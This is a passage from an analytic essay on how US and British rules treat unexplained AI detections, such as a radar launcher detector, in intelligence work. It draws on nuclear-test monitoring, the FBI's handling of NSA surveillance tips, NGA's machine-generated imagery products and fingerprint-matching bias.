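Under the standard, an analyst cites an AI tool much like any other source. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide for practitioners, readers of an imagery detection need to know what the model was trained on, its accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst applied. A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a blog post, adds the model's version, its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and its recall (the share of real launchers that it flags).

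Precision falls when launchers are rare, as the earlier example showed. An analyst who took the figure from tests on a mobilised area and cited it for a scan of peaceful farmland would badly mislead the reader, even though the test result was genuine. The citation is useful only if it includes the test conditions.

The standard also sets tiers by type of product. According to Pangea Research, analytic assessments need full sourcing and a judgment of each source's quality, a digest of reports needs only to identify its sources, and an internal database needs only good metadata. Federal News Network adds that, under the standard, agencies should minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. This is one of the few rules aimed at raw reports. Even a perfect citation would take a reader no higher than level 2 or 3 on the scale, because it describes the tool without explaining the particular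 detection.

### What changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The 2024 framework was guidance that NSM-25 had ordered, so it was almost certainly rescinded too, along with its lists of prohibited and high-impact uses.

NSPM-11 does not set tiers. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. It forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Most of these requirements apply to the system itself, whatever an agency uses it for. A launcher detector could meet all of them, and an analyst still could not tell from the memorandum whether its output belongs in a finished assessment. Crowell & Moring lawyers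 expect the memorandum's principles to reach suppliers as contract requirements, which would also govern the product more than its use (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

The tiers may return in a replacement policy. NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue rules for AI in national security systems. It also ordered a classified annex by the same date. Neither body appears to have published the policy by early December, though officials may have finished it without releasing it.

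The drafters have been instructed to stay as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, so the document will probably resemble those rules, which the budget office set out in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. They keep a high-impact category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. If the drafters copy that category, the lines based on the machine's share in a decision and on the consequences for people will survive in some form. The line around finished analysis might not, because civilian agencies do not produce intelligence assessments and their rules do not need to cover them.

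Commentators disagree about whether the change makes the rules looser or stricter. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes it as one of two June directives that show more caution than the administration's first moves on AI. Klare may be right about the administration's general stance, but EPIC's description fits the tiers better, at least until a replacement appears, because NSPM-11 removed specific limits and put general principles in their place.

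Whether ICD 505 is still in force is less certain. The directive was meant to advance the goals of NSM-25, and it requires the agencies' common approach to AI risk to include at least the framework's restrictions and safeguards. Someone could therefore argue that it is "associated guidance" and ceased to apply in June. The better argument is that it remains in force. Haines issued it under the National Security Act and other laws that NSPM-11 did not affect, and the memorandum directs agencies to update their policies after the new guidance arrives, which implies that existing policies continue until then.

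The limited public evidence supports this. ODNI still listed ICD 505 in mid-July 2026. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the non-governmental Federation of American Scientists, marked several other directives as withdrawn that month, but not ICD 505 or ICS 206-01. However, web pages can be out of date, and both documents may change soon. Even before NSPM-11, a notice on ODNI's *Policies* page announced a review of all the agencies' policies, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the office was drafting new standards.

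If ICD 505 stands, its provisions on accountability, notice and challenge are intact because none of them depends on the framework, but its provisions on risk now refer to a document that the president has withdrawn. Agencies that had already copied the old safeguards into their own policies can keep applying them, but no presidential order now requires it. A federal statute reproduced by Congress.wiki requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", and it names object detection as one of the uses to cover. This duty has a firmer basis because only Congress can repeal the statute. For now, US rules are much clearer about telling readers that a machine was involved than about which uses need more checking.

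### Britain's test of human involvement

Britain appears not to have published an equivalent of the American lists for intelligence work. It has standards for assessments and a separate law on automated decisions about people.

The standards come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the official responsible for analytic quality across government. PHIA (2025) requires assessments to be "auditable", with full references that show the evidence behind each judgment. An analyst could reference the launcher detection, but a reader who checked the reference would find only a label and a score. A year earlier, Hughes and colleagues had recommended extra guidance on AI in national security decisions.

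The law restricts decisions according to both how much they affect someone and how much of the process is automated. Under section 96 of the Data Protection Act, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2018), an intelligence service may not take a decision that significantly affects someone if it rests on entirely automated processing of their personal data. The exceptions are broad, since a service may take such a decision whenever the law requires or authorises it. In that case section 97, *Right to intervene in automated decision-making* (2018), provides for the service to notify the person, who can then ask it to reconsider.

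Under an amendment in force since 5 February 2026, processing counts as entirely automated only if it gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision therefore falls outside section 96 if an official has the chance to overrule the model, even if the official never does. The police face a stricter test under another part of the Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which now depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved. If a police officer approved every flag without looking, a court could find that the decision was still automated, though the same habit in an intelligence service would probably satisfy the law.

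Under section 98 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a person can ask an intelligence service for the reasoning behind any processing whose results the service has applied to them. The American rules contain no such right, and it is the nearest any of these rules comes to requiring an explanation. It helps the person affected rather than the analyst, and only if that person knows the service has processed their data. The Act does not specify whether a general account of the model would be enough, and a service can refuse if national security requires it. Still, the section shows that legislators can write a duty to give reasons into intelligence law.

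### Two hard cases

Suppose a language model uses only the launcher detector's output to draft an assessment that missiles are moving towards a border. An analyst reads the draft, adds one sentence suggesting that ministers consider it before the weekend's talks, and sends it out.

Whether the 2024 framework would have required a warning depends on what "based solely on AI outputs" refers to. If it refers to evidence, the product still needs the warning, because the analyst's sentence adds no evidence. If it refers to authorship, the warning is no longer needed, because the analyst wrote a small part of the product. The high-impact entry is even easier to avoid, because it applied when AI was the sole means of both producing and disseminating the analysis, and a person sent this product out. The broader "principal basis" test might still cover it. ICD 505 fits the case best, since a machine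 that wrote all but one sentence has substantially influenced the result.

The number of words is a poor guide. If the analyst had written "I compared this object with last month's photograph and it is a crane", that one sentence would have overturned the draft. The analyst's original sentence leaves the machine's evidence unchanged, but a rule that counts human contributions would treat the two the same.

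In the second case a detection supplies nine-tenths of the argument and human reporting supplies the rest. In the mobilisation example, one patch of ground in 500 holds a launcher. The model flags 90% of launchers and 0.1% of empty patches, so a flag multiplies the odds of a launcher by 900 and raises the probability from 0.2% to 64%. An informant then reports a launcher on the same road. If the informant knows nothing of the model's output and is twice as likely to report a launcher when one is there as when it is not, the odds double and the probability reaches 78%, which an American analyst could describe as "likely".

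The flag's share of the evidence depends on how the analyst measures it. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the flag contributes log 900 / (log 900 + log 2), or about 91%. In percentage points, it accounts for 82% of the rise in probability if the analyst counts it first and almost all of the rise if the analyst counts it second. If only one patch in 10,000 held a launcher, the informant's report, counted after the flag, would raise the probability from 8% to 15% and seem to account for nearly half of the total rise, although neither the informant nor the model would be more or less reliable than before.

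None of these measures makes the detection the sole basis for the judgment, so the framework's two entries on machine-only analysis would not have applied. The detection is very plausibly a principal basis, but nobody has defined how to calculate that, and an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards could choose a method that let it do so. ICD 505 would require a notice to the reader, but the same watermark could appear on a product in which the machine supplied a third of the evidence.

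A simpler test is to remove the machine's output and see whether the judgment still holds. Without the flag, the informant's report leaves the probability at about 0.4%, too low to support the assessment. Without the model's text, the first analyst has one sentence about the weekend's talks. The test can mislead when the detection and the human evidence would each be enough alone, because removing either then changes little. But analysts can apply it without agreeing on a percentage, and it would catch both products that pass because of the word "solely".

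## The argument for letting unexplained detections direct collection and attention

Once an optical photograph shows a launcher, an analyst can strike out the radar model's flag and the judgment still stands. The lowest tier, which covers re-tasking a satellite and putting a scene in an analyst's queue, depends on this. The argument for letting detections direct collection and attention, without anyone explaining them, has four premises:

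1. A cue asserts nothing. "Photograph this roadside" may waste a satellite pass, but it can't be false, so nobody has to defend it as a finding.
2. The follow-up check does not depend on the model. A camera records the same picture whether a neural network or a bored clerk chose the spot.
3. A wrong cue costs little, usually one satellite picture or a few minutes of attention.
4. Places that the model does not flag are no worse covered than they were before the agency had a model.

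A cue asserts almost nothing, but sending a satellite to the roadside does imply that the roadside is more likely to be worth photographing than the other places the satellite could cover, and that can be wrong. The agency therefore needs a little evidence that the flags pick better places than its previous method did. In the earlier example, one patch of ground in 10,000 held a launcher and a flag was right about 8% of the time. That rate is far too low to support an assessment, but it makes a flagged patch about 800 times likelier to hold a launcher than a patch picked at random. The agency can reasonably use a few satellite passes to test even a model with no track record, because each check shows whether a flag was right and so starts to build the record.

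The other premises are claims of fact, and any of them can fail.

### Discovery and justification

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how someone arrives at an idea (the context of discovery) from how people establish whether it is true (the context of justification). On this view, how a scientist arrived at a hypothesis does not count for or against it. Eamon Duede applies the distinction to neural networks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). He accepts that people usually can't know the high-level rules by which a network turns inputs into outputs, and that this opacity is a serious problem when researchers present an output as a finding. But he argues that the opacity doesn't matter when the output only helps researchers choose what to investigate and they justify the result by other means.

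His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and researchers suspected a connection between them. They trained a network to predict one algebraic invariant, the signature, from a list of geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, well above chance. They then measured how strongly each geometric invariant affected the network's error and identified the three with the largest effect. They used those three to form a conjecture, constructed counterexamples to it, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would hold even if the network's accuracy had been a fluke.

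Duede argues that ranking the geometric quantities only saved computing time and did not explain the network, because the mathematicians could have found the same three quantities by trying combinations of inputs one after another.

The launcher case differs only in the last step. A photograph is weaker evidence than a proof, so the reliability of a confirmed sighting still depends on how the search was done. The earlier scan of a million patches produced 90 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. Suppose a satellite photographs every flagged patch, and analysts recognise all the real launchers but mistake one in 100 of the other objects for a launcher. They will confirm 90 launchers and about 10 cranes or sheds, so a confirmed sighting will be right about 90% of the time.

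The two sets of errors may also be related, because both a radar model and a person looking at a photograph can mistake an object with the length and outline of a launcher for a real one. If analysts mistook one in ten of the wrongly flagged objects for launchers, they would confirm about 100 false launchers and 90 real ones, so fewer than half of the confirmed sightings would be right. Using a different sensor therefore doesn't make a check independent unless its errors also differ from the model's. Whoever writes the judgment also needs to know how many flags people checked before they got this photograph, whereas a mathematician reading a proof doesn't need to know how many conjectures failed first.

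Duede is arguing against philosophers such as Kathleen Creel, who wrote in 2020 that scientists, modellers and the public all need transparency. One of her reasons is that it helps people detect artefacts, meaning results that come from the tool and not from the thing under study. This applies to leads as well as findings. The radar network that Shaya tested had learned to recognise vehicles partly from the ground around them. A detector that did the same would keep directing satellites to the kind of ground where the launchers in its training data had stood. An agency could check the flags and find that too many were wrong without understanding the model, which supports Duede. But it would learn nothing about launchers on other kinds of ground because it would not have looked there, so his argument holds only for what the follow-up examines.

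### Nuclear-test-ban monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has separated leads from findings in this way for more than two decades. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) in the atmosphere, and send the recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. A nuclear explosion produces such signals, but so do icebergs, whales, the airguns that oil companies use in surveys and more than 100 earthquakes on a typical day. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes how the centre sorts the signals.

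Software first examines each station's recordings separately, picks out signals and measures their time, size and direction. It works out which signals from different stations came from the same event, and member states can see the resulting list of events within an hour. The software also requests data from auxiliary seismic stations to locate the listed events better. These requests are cues in the strict sense, since they direct extra collection at a particular event and no person approves them. A second list, which adds the auxiliary data and the slower infrasound signals, follows within four hours, and a third within six.

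People get involved only at this point. Analysts review every event on the third list, delete false ones, correct the locations, separate events the software has merged and rejoin any it has split. They also search the data for events the software missed. The centre publishes the results as its Reviewed Event Bulletin.

More software then compares the reviewed events with known natural patterns. An earthquake typically produces small P-waves, the faster of two kinds of wave that travel through the Earth, and large S-waves, while an explosion usually does the reverse. Great depth also rules out an explosion, because nobody can place a bomb that far down. The software removes events that look natural and lists the rest in another bulletin as potentially suspicious. The centre leaves it to the member states to decide what an event was.

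The analysts change the automatic list a great deal. According to CTBTO, their review reduces the number of events that meet the centre's criteria by about half. They also add events. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023) finds that about 20% of the events in the analysts' version were missing from the third automatic list. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre*, put the share that analysts add by scanning the data at 17 to 21%.

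The halving is a net figure, since analysts add events as well as remove them, but these numbers together give a rough idea of how many automatic events they reject. If the software lists 100 events and the reviewed bulletin contains 50, about 10 of the 50 are additions and 40 come from the software. Analysts have therefore removed about 60 of the original 100, because the events were not real, did not meet the criteria or were merged with others. A government that treated the third automatic list as a set of findings would often be wrong, but the list is useful for showing analysts where to look, since it takes some work to check and supplies about four-fifths of the final bulletin.

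The later screening step leaves even more to people. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, drawing on 25 years of statistics, report that the software usually screens out 32% of reviewed events and evaluates another 14% without screening them out. It lacks enough data on 19% and does not evaluate the remaining 35% because they are below magnitude 3.5. It therefore reaches no result on more than half of the events, and these stay on the list that states receive.

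The comparison with the launcher is limited, however. The centre's analysts can open the recordings and see whether a P-wave arrived at each station when it should have. They can therefore reach level 4 on the scale of understanding for many events, while a radar analyst may have only a few bright pixels to examine. Their check is also less independent than an optical photograph, because they mostly re-examine the recordings that triggered the software. The centre's experience is good evidence for keeping leads apart from findings, but weaker evidence that leads are safe when nobody can explain them.

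### Tips marked "for lead purposes only"

FBI agents had far less to examine when tips from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, began to reach them in the autumn of 2001. Under the President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind, NSA collected records of phone calls and emails in bulk. According to a March 2009 working draft by the NSA Inspector General, analysts started with a number or address that they linked to terrorism, then mapped everyone in contact with it and, typically, everyone in contact with those people. Software also alerted them when an approved number had a new direct contact. If the analysts thought a result might be linked to terrorism, they sent it to the FBI and the CIA.

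NSA kept a written justification for each tip, so its staff could explain the tips. The agents who received them could not, because NSA concealed its role to protect its methods. Although people selected these tips and a model selects the launcher flags, the agents were in much the same position as an analyst who sees a box on a radar image and cannot tell why the model drew it.

*A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2009) describes the handling rules. In the program's early months, two analysts at FBI headquarters looked up each number in the bureau's databases and forwarded it to the field office for its area. Their messages attributed the information to "an established and reliable source" and marked it "for lead purposes only". Agents could not use it in affidavits, court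 proceedings or subpoenas.

The FBI adopted this lead-only rule to keep the source secret, not because it doubted the tips. Other parts of the same messages encouraged agents to take the tips seriously, and most of the early ones went out as "action" leads, which obliged the field office to act on them. Michael Hayden, NSA's director at the time, later told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that the FBI had taken the leads for "something certain" when they were only "narrow threads". The premise that a cue asserts nothing failed here because the wording of the messages vouched for their source and demanded action, which implied that the tips were likely to be right.

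Agents complained that they had too little background to decide what to do with a phone number or whether they had grounds to open an investigation. When they called headquarters, the analyst could only repeat that the source was sensitive and reliable. Some thought the FBI was sending their own information back to them, because they already knew the number and couldn't see that NSA had found a new foreign contact for it. One supervisor said the leads turned field offices into "insurance carriers", responsible for investigating every lead but without the details they needed to rank them. A manager of the headquarters unit that handled the leads found it "uncomfortable" to hear little back except "You're sending us garbage."

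The public version of the review omits the total number of tips. Dawn's *FBI, NSA were at odds after 9/11* (2006), relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that, according to officials, hundreds of agents checked thousands of tips a month, and virtually all the tips led to dead ends or innocent Americans. The NSA Inspector General counted 490 reports up to January 2007, but included only those that drew on the contents of communications. Most of the tips came from the calling records.

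In January 2006 the FBI spent a week tracing a random sample of the tips it had received since 2001. It counted a tip as significant if the tip led to identifying a terrorist, deporting a suspected terrorist, or recruiting someone who could report on terrorists. Only 1.2% of the sampled tips were significant. A second study, which covered email tips from August 2004 to January 2006, found no significant tips, although many of the investigations were still open.

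The 1.2% is probably too low. Headquarters had never sent out 28% of the sampled tips, and field offices had reported no results for another 22%, but the study counted both groups as failures. Among the half with known results, the share was about 2.4%. The definition of a significant result was also narrow, since a tip that only caused agents to open an investigation didn't count. Depending on which tips one includes, the FBI got one significant result from roughly every 40 to 80 tips.

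A source of leads can still be useful with a hit rate like that. Most agencies would welcome radar flags that were right only 2% of the time if a satellite with spare time could check them automatically. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, told the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General that a low hit rate would not lead him to "dismiss the potency of a program". Whether a low rate is acceptable depends on the resources each check takes and the value of a success. The FBI could not easily judge this because until October 2004 it did not require field offices to report what happened to the tips.

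The review concluded that the information was valuable in some cases but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The agents it covered at two field offices could not name any of their own cases in which a tip had mattered much, though they generally thought the tips might prove useful later.

A former section chief at headquarters wanted NSA to let the head of every field office know about the programme so that they could decide properly how to handle the tips. That proposal may be the most telling detail for the premise that cues take little effort to handle. A cue takes little time when the person who receives it can discard it quickly, which often requires some idea of the reasons behind it. Headquarters partly made up for the lack of reasons by adding rankings and getting better at removing weak tips before they went out. An agency that sends unexplained radar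 flags to busy people could similarly provide a measured track record, or let software make the first check.

### Collection that reaches people

Following up a telephone number nearly always involves looking into someone's life, whereas photographing an empty road intrudes on nobody. An FBI agent with a tip would typically search government and commercial databases and might then interview the subscriber. The searches could reveal where people worked, where they had travelled and who their relatives were. Agents generally loaded the results into FBI databases even after concluding that the person had no link to terrorism.

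An accurate tip could still point to an innocent person. In Seattle, several interviews revealed that the suspicious foreign calls had come from a prepaid service in local shops, used by people who had no telephone at home and were often calling relatives. Someone involved in terrorism may well have used the same service.

Further steps were more intrusive. To learn who owned a number, the FBI used national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. Before July 2003, agents often opened an investigation of a number just to send one. Headquarters then took over issuing the letters and did so from an administrative file, a practice that the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found contrary to FBI policy.

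Information from the programme also reached wiretap applications, even though the tips were labelled as leads only and banned from affidavits and court proceedings. James Baker ran the Justice Department office that submitted such applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A few months after the September 11 attacks, he noticed "strange, unattributed language" in one of them about connections between telephone numbers. The lawyer responsible for the application could not find out where the language had come from. Baker refused to let the application go forward, but in January 2002 he found similar language in another.

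The Department of Justice eventually introduced a proper check in 2004. Whenever an application contained a number that had also appeared in a tip, lawyers had to show that the FBI had an interest in the number independently of the programme, or would inevitably have discovered it. This is very close to asking whether a judgment would hold without the machine's output. A senior FBI lawyer said the bureau already knew the number in nearly every case. The checks took a lot of time, but the department's Office of the Inspector General found no instance in which they had stopped the FBI from obtaining surveillance.

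Defenders of a permissive tier can answer that any serious inquiry affects innocent people, and that a database search is far less intrusive than an arrest. Hayden also thought the programme had helped to show that terrorists were less embedded in the United States than officials had feared, which would give even the tips that led nowhere some value. But those tips are reassuring only if the programme's tips would have led to any terrorists who were there, and neither FBI study measured whether they would have.

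An agency also cannot rely on follow-up to correct mistakes before they do harm. In one case, the FBI obtained emergency authority to tap a telephone number that it had wrongly linked to a suspect through an open-source search. NSA then began collecting the contents of calls on the same number. Agents discovered the error by watching the suspect, but only after the surveillance had begun. The error came from the search rather than a tip, but a mistaken tip could have the same effect.

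A narrower tier would be better. An unexplained detection could freely prompt a photograph of a road, but a search of someone's records or an interview would have to meet a separate requirement, whatever the agency called the detection. Limits on keeping the results would also help. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General recommended tracking how much personal information about Americans these checks gathered and how the FBI used it, so that overseers could consider whether the information should be kept and for how long.

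### Places the model does not flag

The premise that unflagged places are no worse off holds only if the agency has spare capacity. Suppose that 10,000 scenes arrive each night and analysts can examine 200 of them. If they choose at random, each scene has a 2% chance of being examined. If a model flags 150 scenes and the analysts examine those first, they can examine only 50 of the other 9,850, and the chance for each of those falls to about 0.5%.

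The agency will probably still find many more launchers than before, because it examines every scene in which the model detects one. But a launcher under a kind of netting absent from the training data is now only a quarter as likely to be found as before. The agency is more likely to miss targets that differ from the training data, and a missile brigade can try to alter its vehicles so that they do.

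The FBI tips suggest how such crowding out happens. One supervisor said that very few of the tips would have been priorities without their special status, and that he was not free to rank them as he thought their contents deserved. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General did not measure what other work the agents put off, but it recommended that the FBI regularly assess whether to spend limited resources on investigating all the leads that NSA was still sending. An agency can also reserve some of its analysts' time for work other than the flags, although it will be tempted to take that time when under pressure.

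Misses are harder to deal with because checking the flags never reveals them. An agency could confirm every flag its model raised and still not know how many launchers the model had missed. To find out, someone has to examine material that the model did not flag. The data centre in Vienna does this routinely, which is how it knows that its software misses about a fifth of the events in the final bulletin.

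According to Ali and Alamneh, the bulletin listed 815,005 events from 2000 through 2024, or about 89 a day. If the 17 to 21% share held throughout, analysts added 15 to 19 events on an average day. The great majority of these were below magnitude 4, and the software often missed events in regions with high background noise. Small events matter for the treaty because a small explosion would produce a small signal. These figures show how much can remain in the material software leaves unflagged, though not whether people pay less attention to that material once software has been through it.

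The analysts search by inspecting the recordings by eye, especially after large earthquakes, and by using tools that display when waves from a possible event should have reached each station. They can also press a button to see likely missed events suggested by NET-VISA, a machine-learning model. This makes the search faster, but one model then partly guides the search for another's mistakes. If both tend to miss the same kind of event, analysts are likely to catch it only by inspecting the recordings by eye.

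The launcher analysts cannot inspect everything, so they would have to sample, and random samples reveal little about rare targets. Suppose they use their 50 spare looks each night to check randomly chosen unflagged scenes, and after 30 nights they have found no launcher in any of the 1,500. If a share p of unflagged scenes held launchers, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.2%. The analysts could therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 0.2% of unflagged scenes held a launcher. But 0.2% of the 9,850 unflagged scenes each night is about 20, so a month of checks would not have ruled out 20 missed launchers a night.

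They would learn more by choosing the sample deliberately, adding more images of terrain and radar angles that were scarce in the training data and of places where other sources suggest launchers might be. The agency could also park its own launchers, or realistic copies, on ground that the satellite scans, and count how many the model flags. It would then know how many launchers there were to find, which it cannot learn by sampling foreign countryside.

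## The bar on finished assessments

Suppose the cloud still covers the farmland by evening, so no satellite can photograph the roadside and the analyst has only the radar model's flag. A minister wants to know tonight whether missiles are moving towards the border. Under the lead-only rule, the analyst can't use the flag in the answer. Analytic standards such as ICD 203 suggest four reasons for this: the analyst must answer for the judgment, describe the quality of the method behind it, weigh the alternatives and say what would change the conclusion. A good track record is enough to meet some of these requirements, but others require an explanation of the detection.

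### What the analyst owes the reader

McMahon argues that analysts must remain responsible for their assessments whatever tools they use. He proposes adding a passage to ICD 203 requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. An analyst can do much of this with an unexplained detection. In the mobilisation example, about 64% of flags were right, so the analyst can write "likely", give the error rates and say which tests they came from. If the object turns out to be a crane, the assessment is still defensible, because judgments with a 64% chance of being right should be wrong about a third of the time.

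McMahon's passage may not apply to the flag, because he limits it to analysts' judgments and excludes data that machine learning has already processed. The flag looks like processed data because it is a box with coordinates, but the label "launcher" is already an interpretation.

To describe the method's quality, the analyst needs its track record, and an explanation of one detection would add little. Hughes and colleagues hold the organisation that produces an assessment responsible for evaluating the model's accuracy and error rates. They also cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time, as the data they were used on drifted away from their training data. An analyst who quotes an error rate should therefore say when it was measured.

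Weighing alternatives is harder, but a track record still helps if the testers recorded which objects the model confuses with launchers. Suppose the model flags 90% of launchers and 5% of mobile cranes, and the district has 20 cranes for every launcher. For each launcher in the district, the analyst should expect 0.9 correct flags and one flagged crane. So even without understanding the model, the analyst can work out that a flagged object is slightly more likely to be a crane than a launcher.

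The analyst has no such rate for an alternative that the testers never tried, such as an inflatable decoy. In an analysis of alternatives, McMahon expects the analyst to say why the rejected explanation was less persuasive and where it is weak. To reject the decoy this way, the analyst needs an observation about the object, such as ruts too deep for an inflatable to have made. The analyst could get this from another sensor without learning anything about the model.

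The last duty is the strongest argument for explanations. The analyst can easily name events that would overturn the judgment, such as a photograph that shows a crane's jib. It is harder, as Rudin pointed out, to combine a model's output with new information about something the model may already have used. Suppose a local report reveals that a farmer made the tracks leading off the road. The flag loses most of its value if the model relied on the tracks, but none if it relied on the object's shape, and the analyst can't tell from an error rate which one the model used.

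These reasons support restricting unexplained detections in finished assessments, but not banning them completely. A detection could reasonably enter an assessment as one piece of evidence if the detector has a recent track record in similar conditions and the assessment states its error rates. It should not be the only basis for a judgment where an adversary may be using decoys, or where later reports about the scene could undermine it in ways nobody can trace. Hughes and colleagues also point out that refusing to use AI could itself breach the British standard that assessments be comprehensive.

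### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

NGA, the US imagery agency, appears to have gone much further than this. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was sending out intelligence products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him calling them "100 percent machine-generated" and reports that they circulate at the highest levels of the US government. Whitworth wanted military commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know that no person had touched what they were reading.

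Very little is public about what the products contain. The label includes a matrix that shows which steps a machine performed, for instance whether it interpreted the image or only distributed the result. Software fills in the details for each product. NGA declined to release an image of the template or the full wording. The best clue is an August 2024 interview in which Whitworth said that computer vision makes detections and then "sometimes renders automatic findings and text" (Defense Writers Group, 2024). An NGA press release a few days later also mentioned progress in "auto reporting" (NGA, 2024). The typical product is therefore probably a short text that states what the model found, where and when. It is unknown whether any products also include an interpretation of what was found.

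Whitworth also described an exception for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, where he said the model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". The month before, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) had named warning, targeting and safety as the core of the agency's work. Taken literally, the exception covers most of what NGA does, including the launcher. But he said "may", and NGA has not made clear whether this is a rule or advice.

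The agency's main safeguard is accreditation. Under a pilot programme called AGAIM, assessors evaluate how developers built and tested a model. NGA also set criteria for model cards, standard records that Hughes and colleagues describe as covering matters like a model's training data, limitations and intended use. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one used in Maven and one developed by another intelligence organisation. It was by then sifting through millions of detections a day. Whitworth had told reporters that he would expect any call made at "GEOINT levels of certainty", such as "probable", to rely on an accredited model. He did not say whether every machine-generated product came from an accredited model.

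Accreditation could take a detection to level 2 or 3 on the scale of understanding, depending on how closely the tests resemble the place where the model is used, but it cannot provide a reason for an individual detection. Hughes and colleagues had recommended a two-part British scheme. A central programme would set minimum requirements, and each organisation would then test a system on the problem it wanted to solve. The organisation's own tests matter more for the launcher, because a well-built model can still do badly on unfamiliar farmland. NGA's public descriptions of accreditation mostly concern minimum requirements.

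Accreditation has since expanded. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that in May 2026 the agency invited companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day process, and that accreditation could help a firm win government contracts. The accreditation campaign ends on 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). Neither outlet reports what error rate a model must achieve to pass. ExecutiveGov mentions that NGA has set new AI standards since it introduced the labels, but describes the purpose of the standards as processing the surge in satellite data reliably.

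The agency's new director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, took over in November 2025 and told a conference the following May that NGA was still finalising a framework for becoming an "AI first organization". Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI "does not replace human judgment" and that people will stay involved in the decisions that matter most. She left the question "What does this actually mean?" to human analysts. Her emphasis is more cautious than Whitworth's, though the article reports no change to the machine-generated products.

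On the public evidence, these products are labelled detections rather than finished assessments. Nothing NGA has disclosed shows a machine-written product that gives a judgment with its reasoning and uncertainty. The machine-written product that the CIA disclosed in April 2026 may be a better counterexample to the bar. But NGA's products weaken the bar's purpose. A president who reads that a launcher stands near a border will probably conclude that missiles are on the move, and no analyst will have first considered whether the object is a crane or a decoy. Whitworth said that the label lets readers "assess and possibly ask additional questions". If no analyst has looked at the image, NGA will have to start the analysis after a reader asks.

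In a 2025 interview with The Cipher Brief, Whitworth said that in 36 years of work on targeting he had always looked for several overlapping sources that supported the same identification. That is more evidence than one model can give. He also said the task is difficult because the object typically fills only about 0.02 per cent of the image.

### Whether a cue stays out of the judgment

Now suppose the cloud does clear. The satellite photographs the roadside, and the analyst writes an assessment that cites only the photograph. The assessment formally complies with the bar. But the analyst opened the photograph knowing that a model had detected a launcher in it, and a blurred shape may look more like a launcher to someone who expects one.

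Fingerprint examiners work in a similar way. When police find a print at a crime scene, a computer searches a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints. The ranking is only a cue, and the examiner is supposed to decide from the prints alone. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested whether examiners do this. As part of normal casework, they gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 candidates each, or 55,200 comparisons. They varied the matching print's position in the list without changing the prints themselves.

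Position on the list affected how often examiners wrongly rejected the matching print or wrongly called the comparison inconclusive. When they identified the wrong person, they were more likely to pick someone near the top, and they made these errors even when the correct print was further down the list.

Examiners sensibly concentrate on the top of a list, because the computer usually puts the best candidates there. In ordinary work this saves time and does little harm. But the experiment shows that the computer's ranking influenced experts who believed they were judging the evidence. If they then reported a match as the result of their own examination, a court would count the computer's opinion twice, the second time as if it were the examiner's independent opinion. Intelligence analysts call this problem circular reporting when it arises between sources.

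After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI computer searched for matches to a print found on a bag of detonators and returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners declared a match, and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's inspector general, identified two causes of the error that also apply to the launcher. A search of a very large database is likely to turn up an unusually close lookalike, and once the examiners had seen Mayfield's print, they began to find its features in the blurred print from Madrid.

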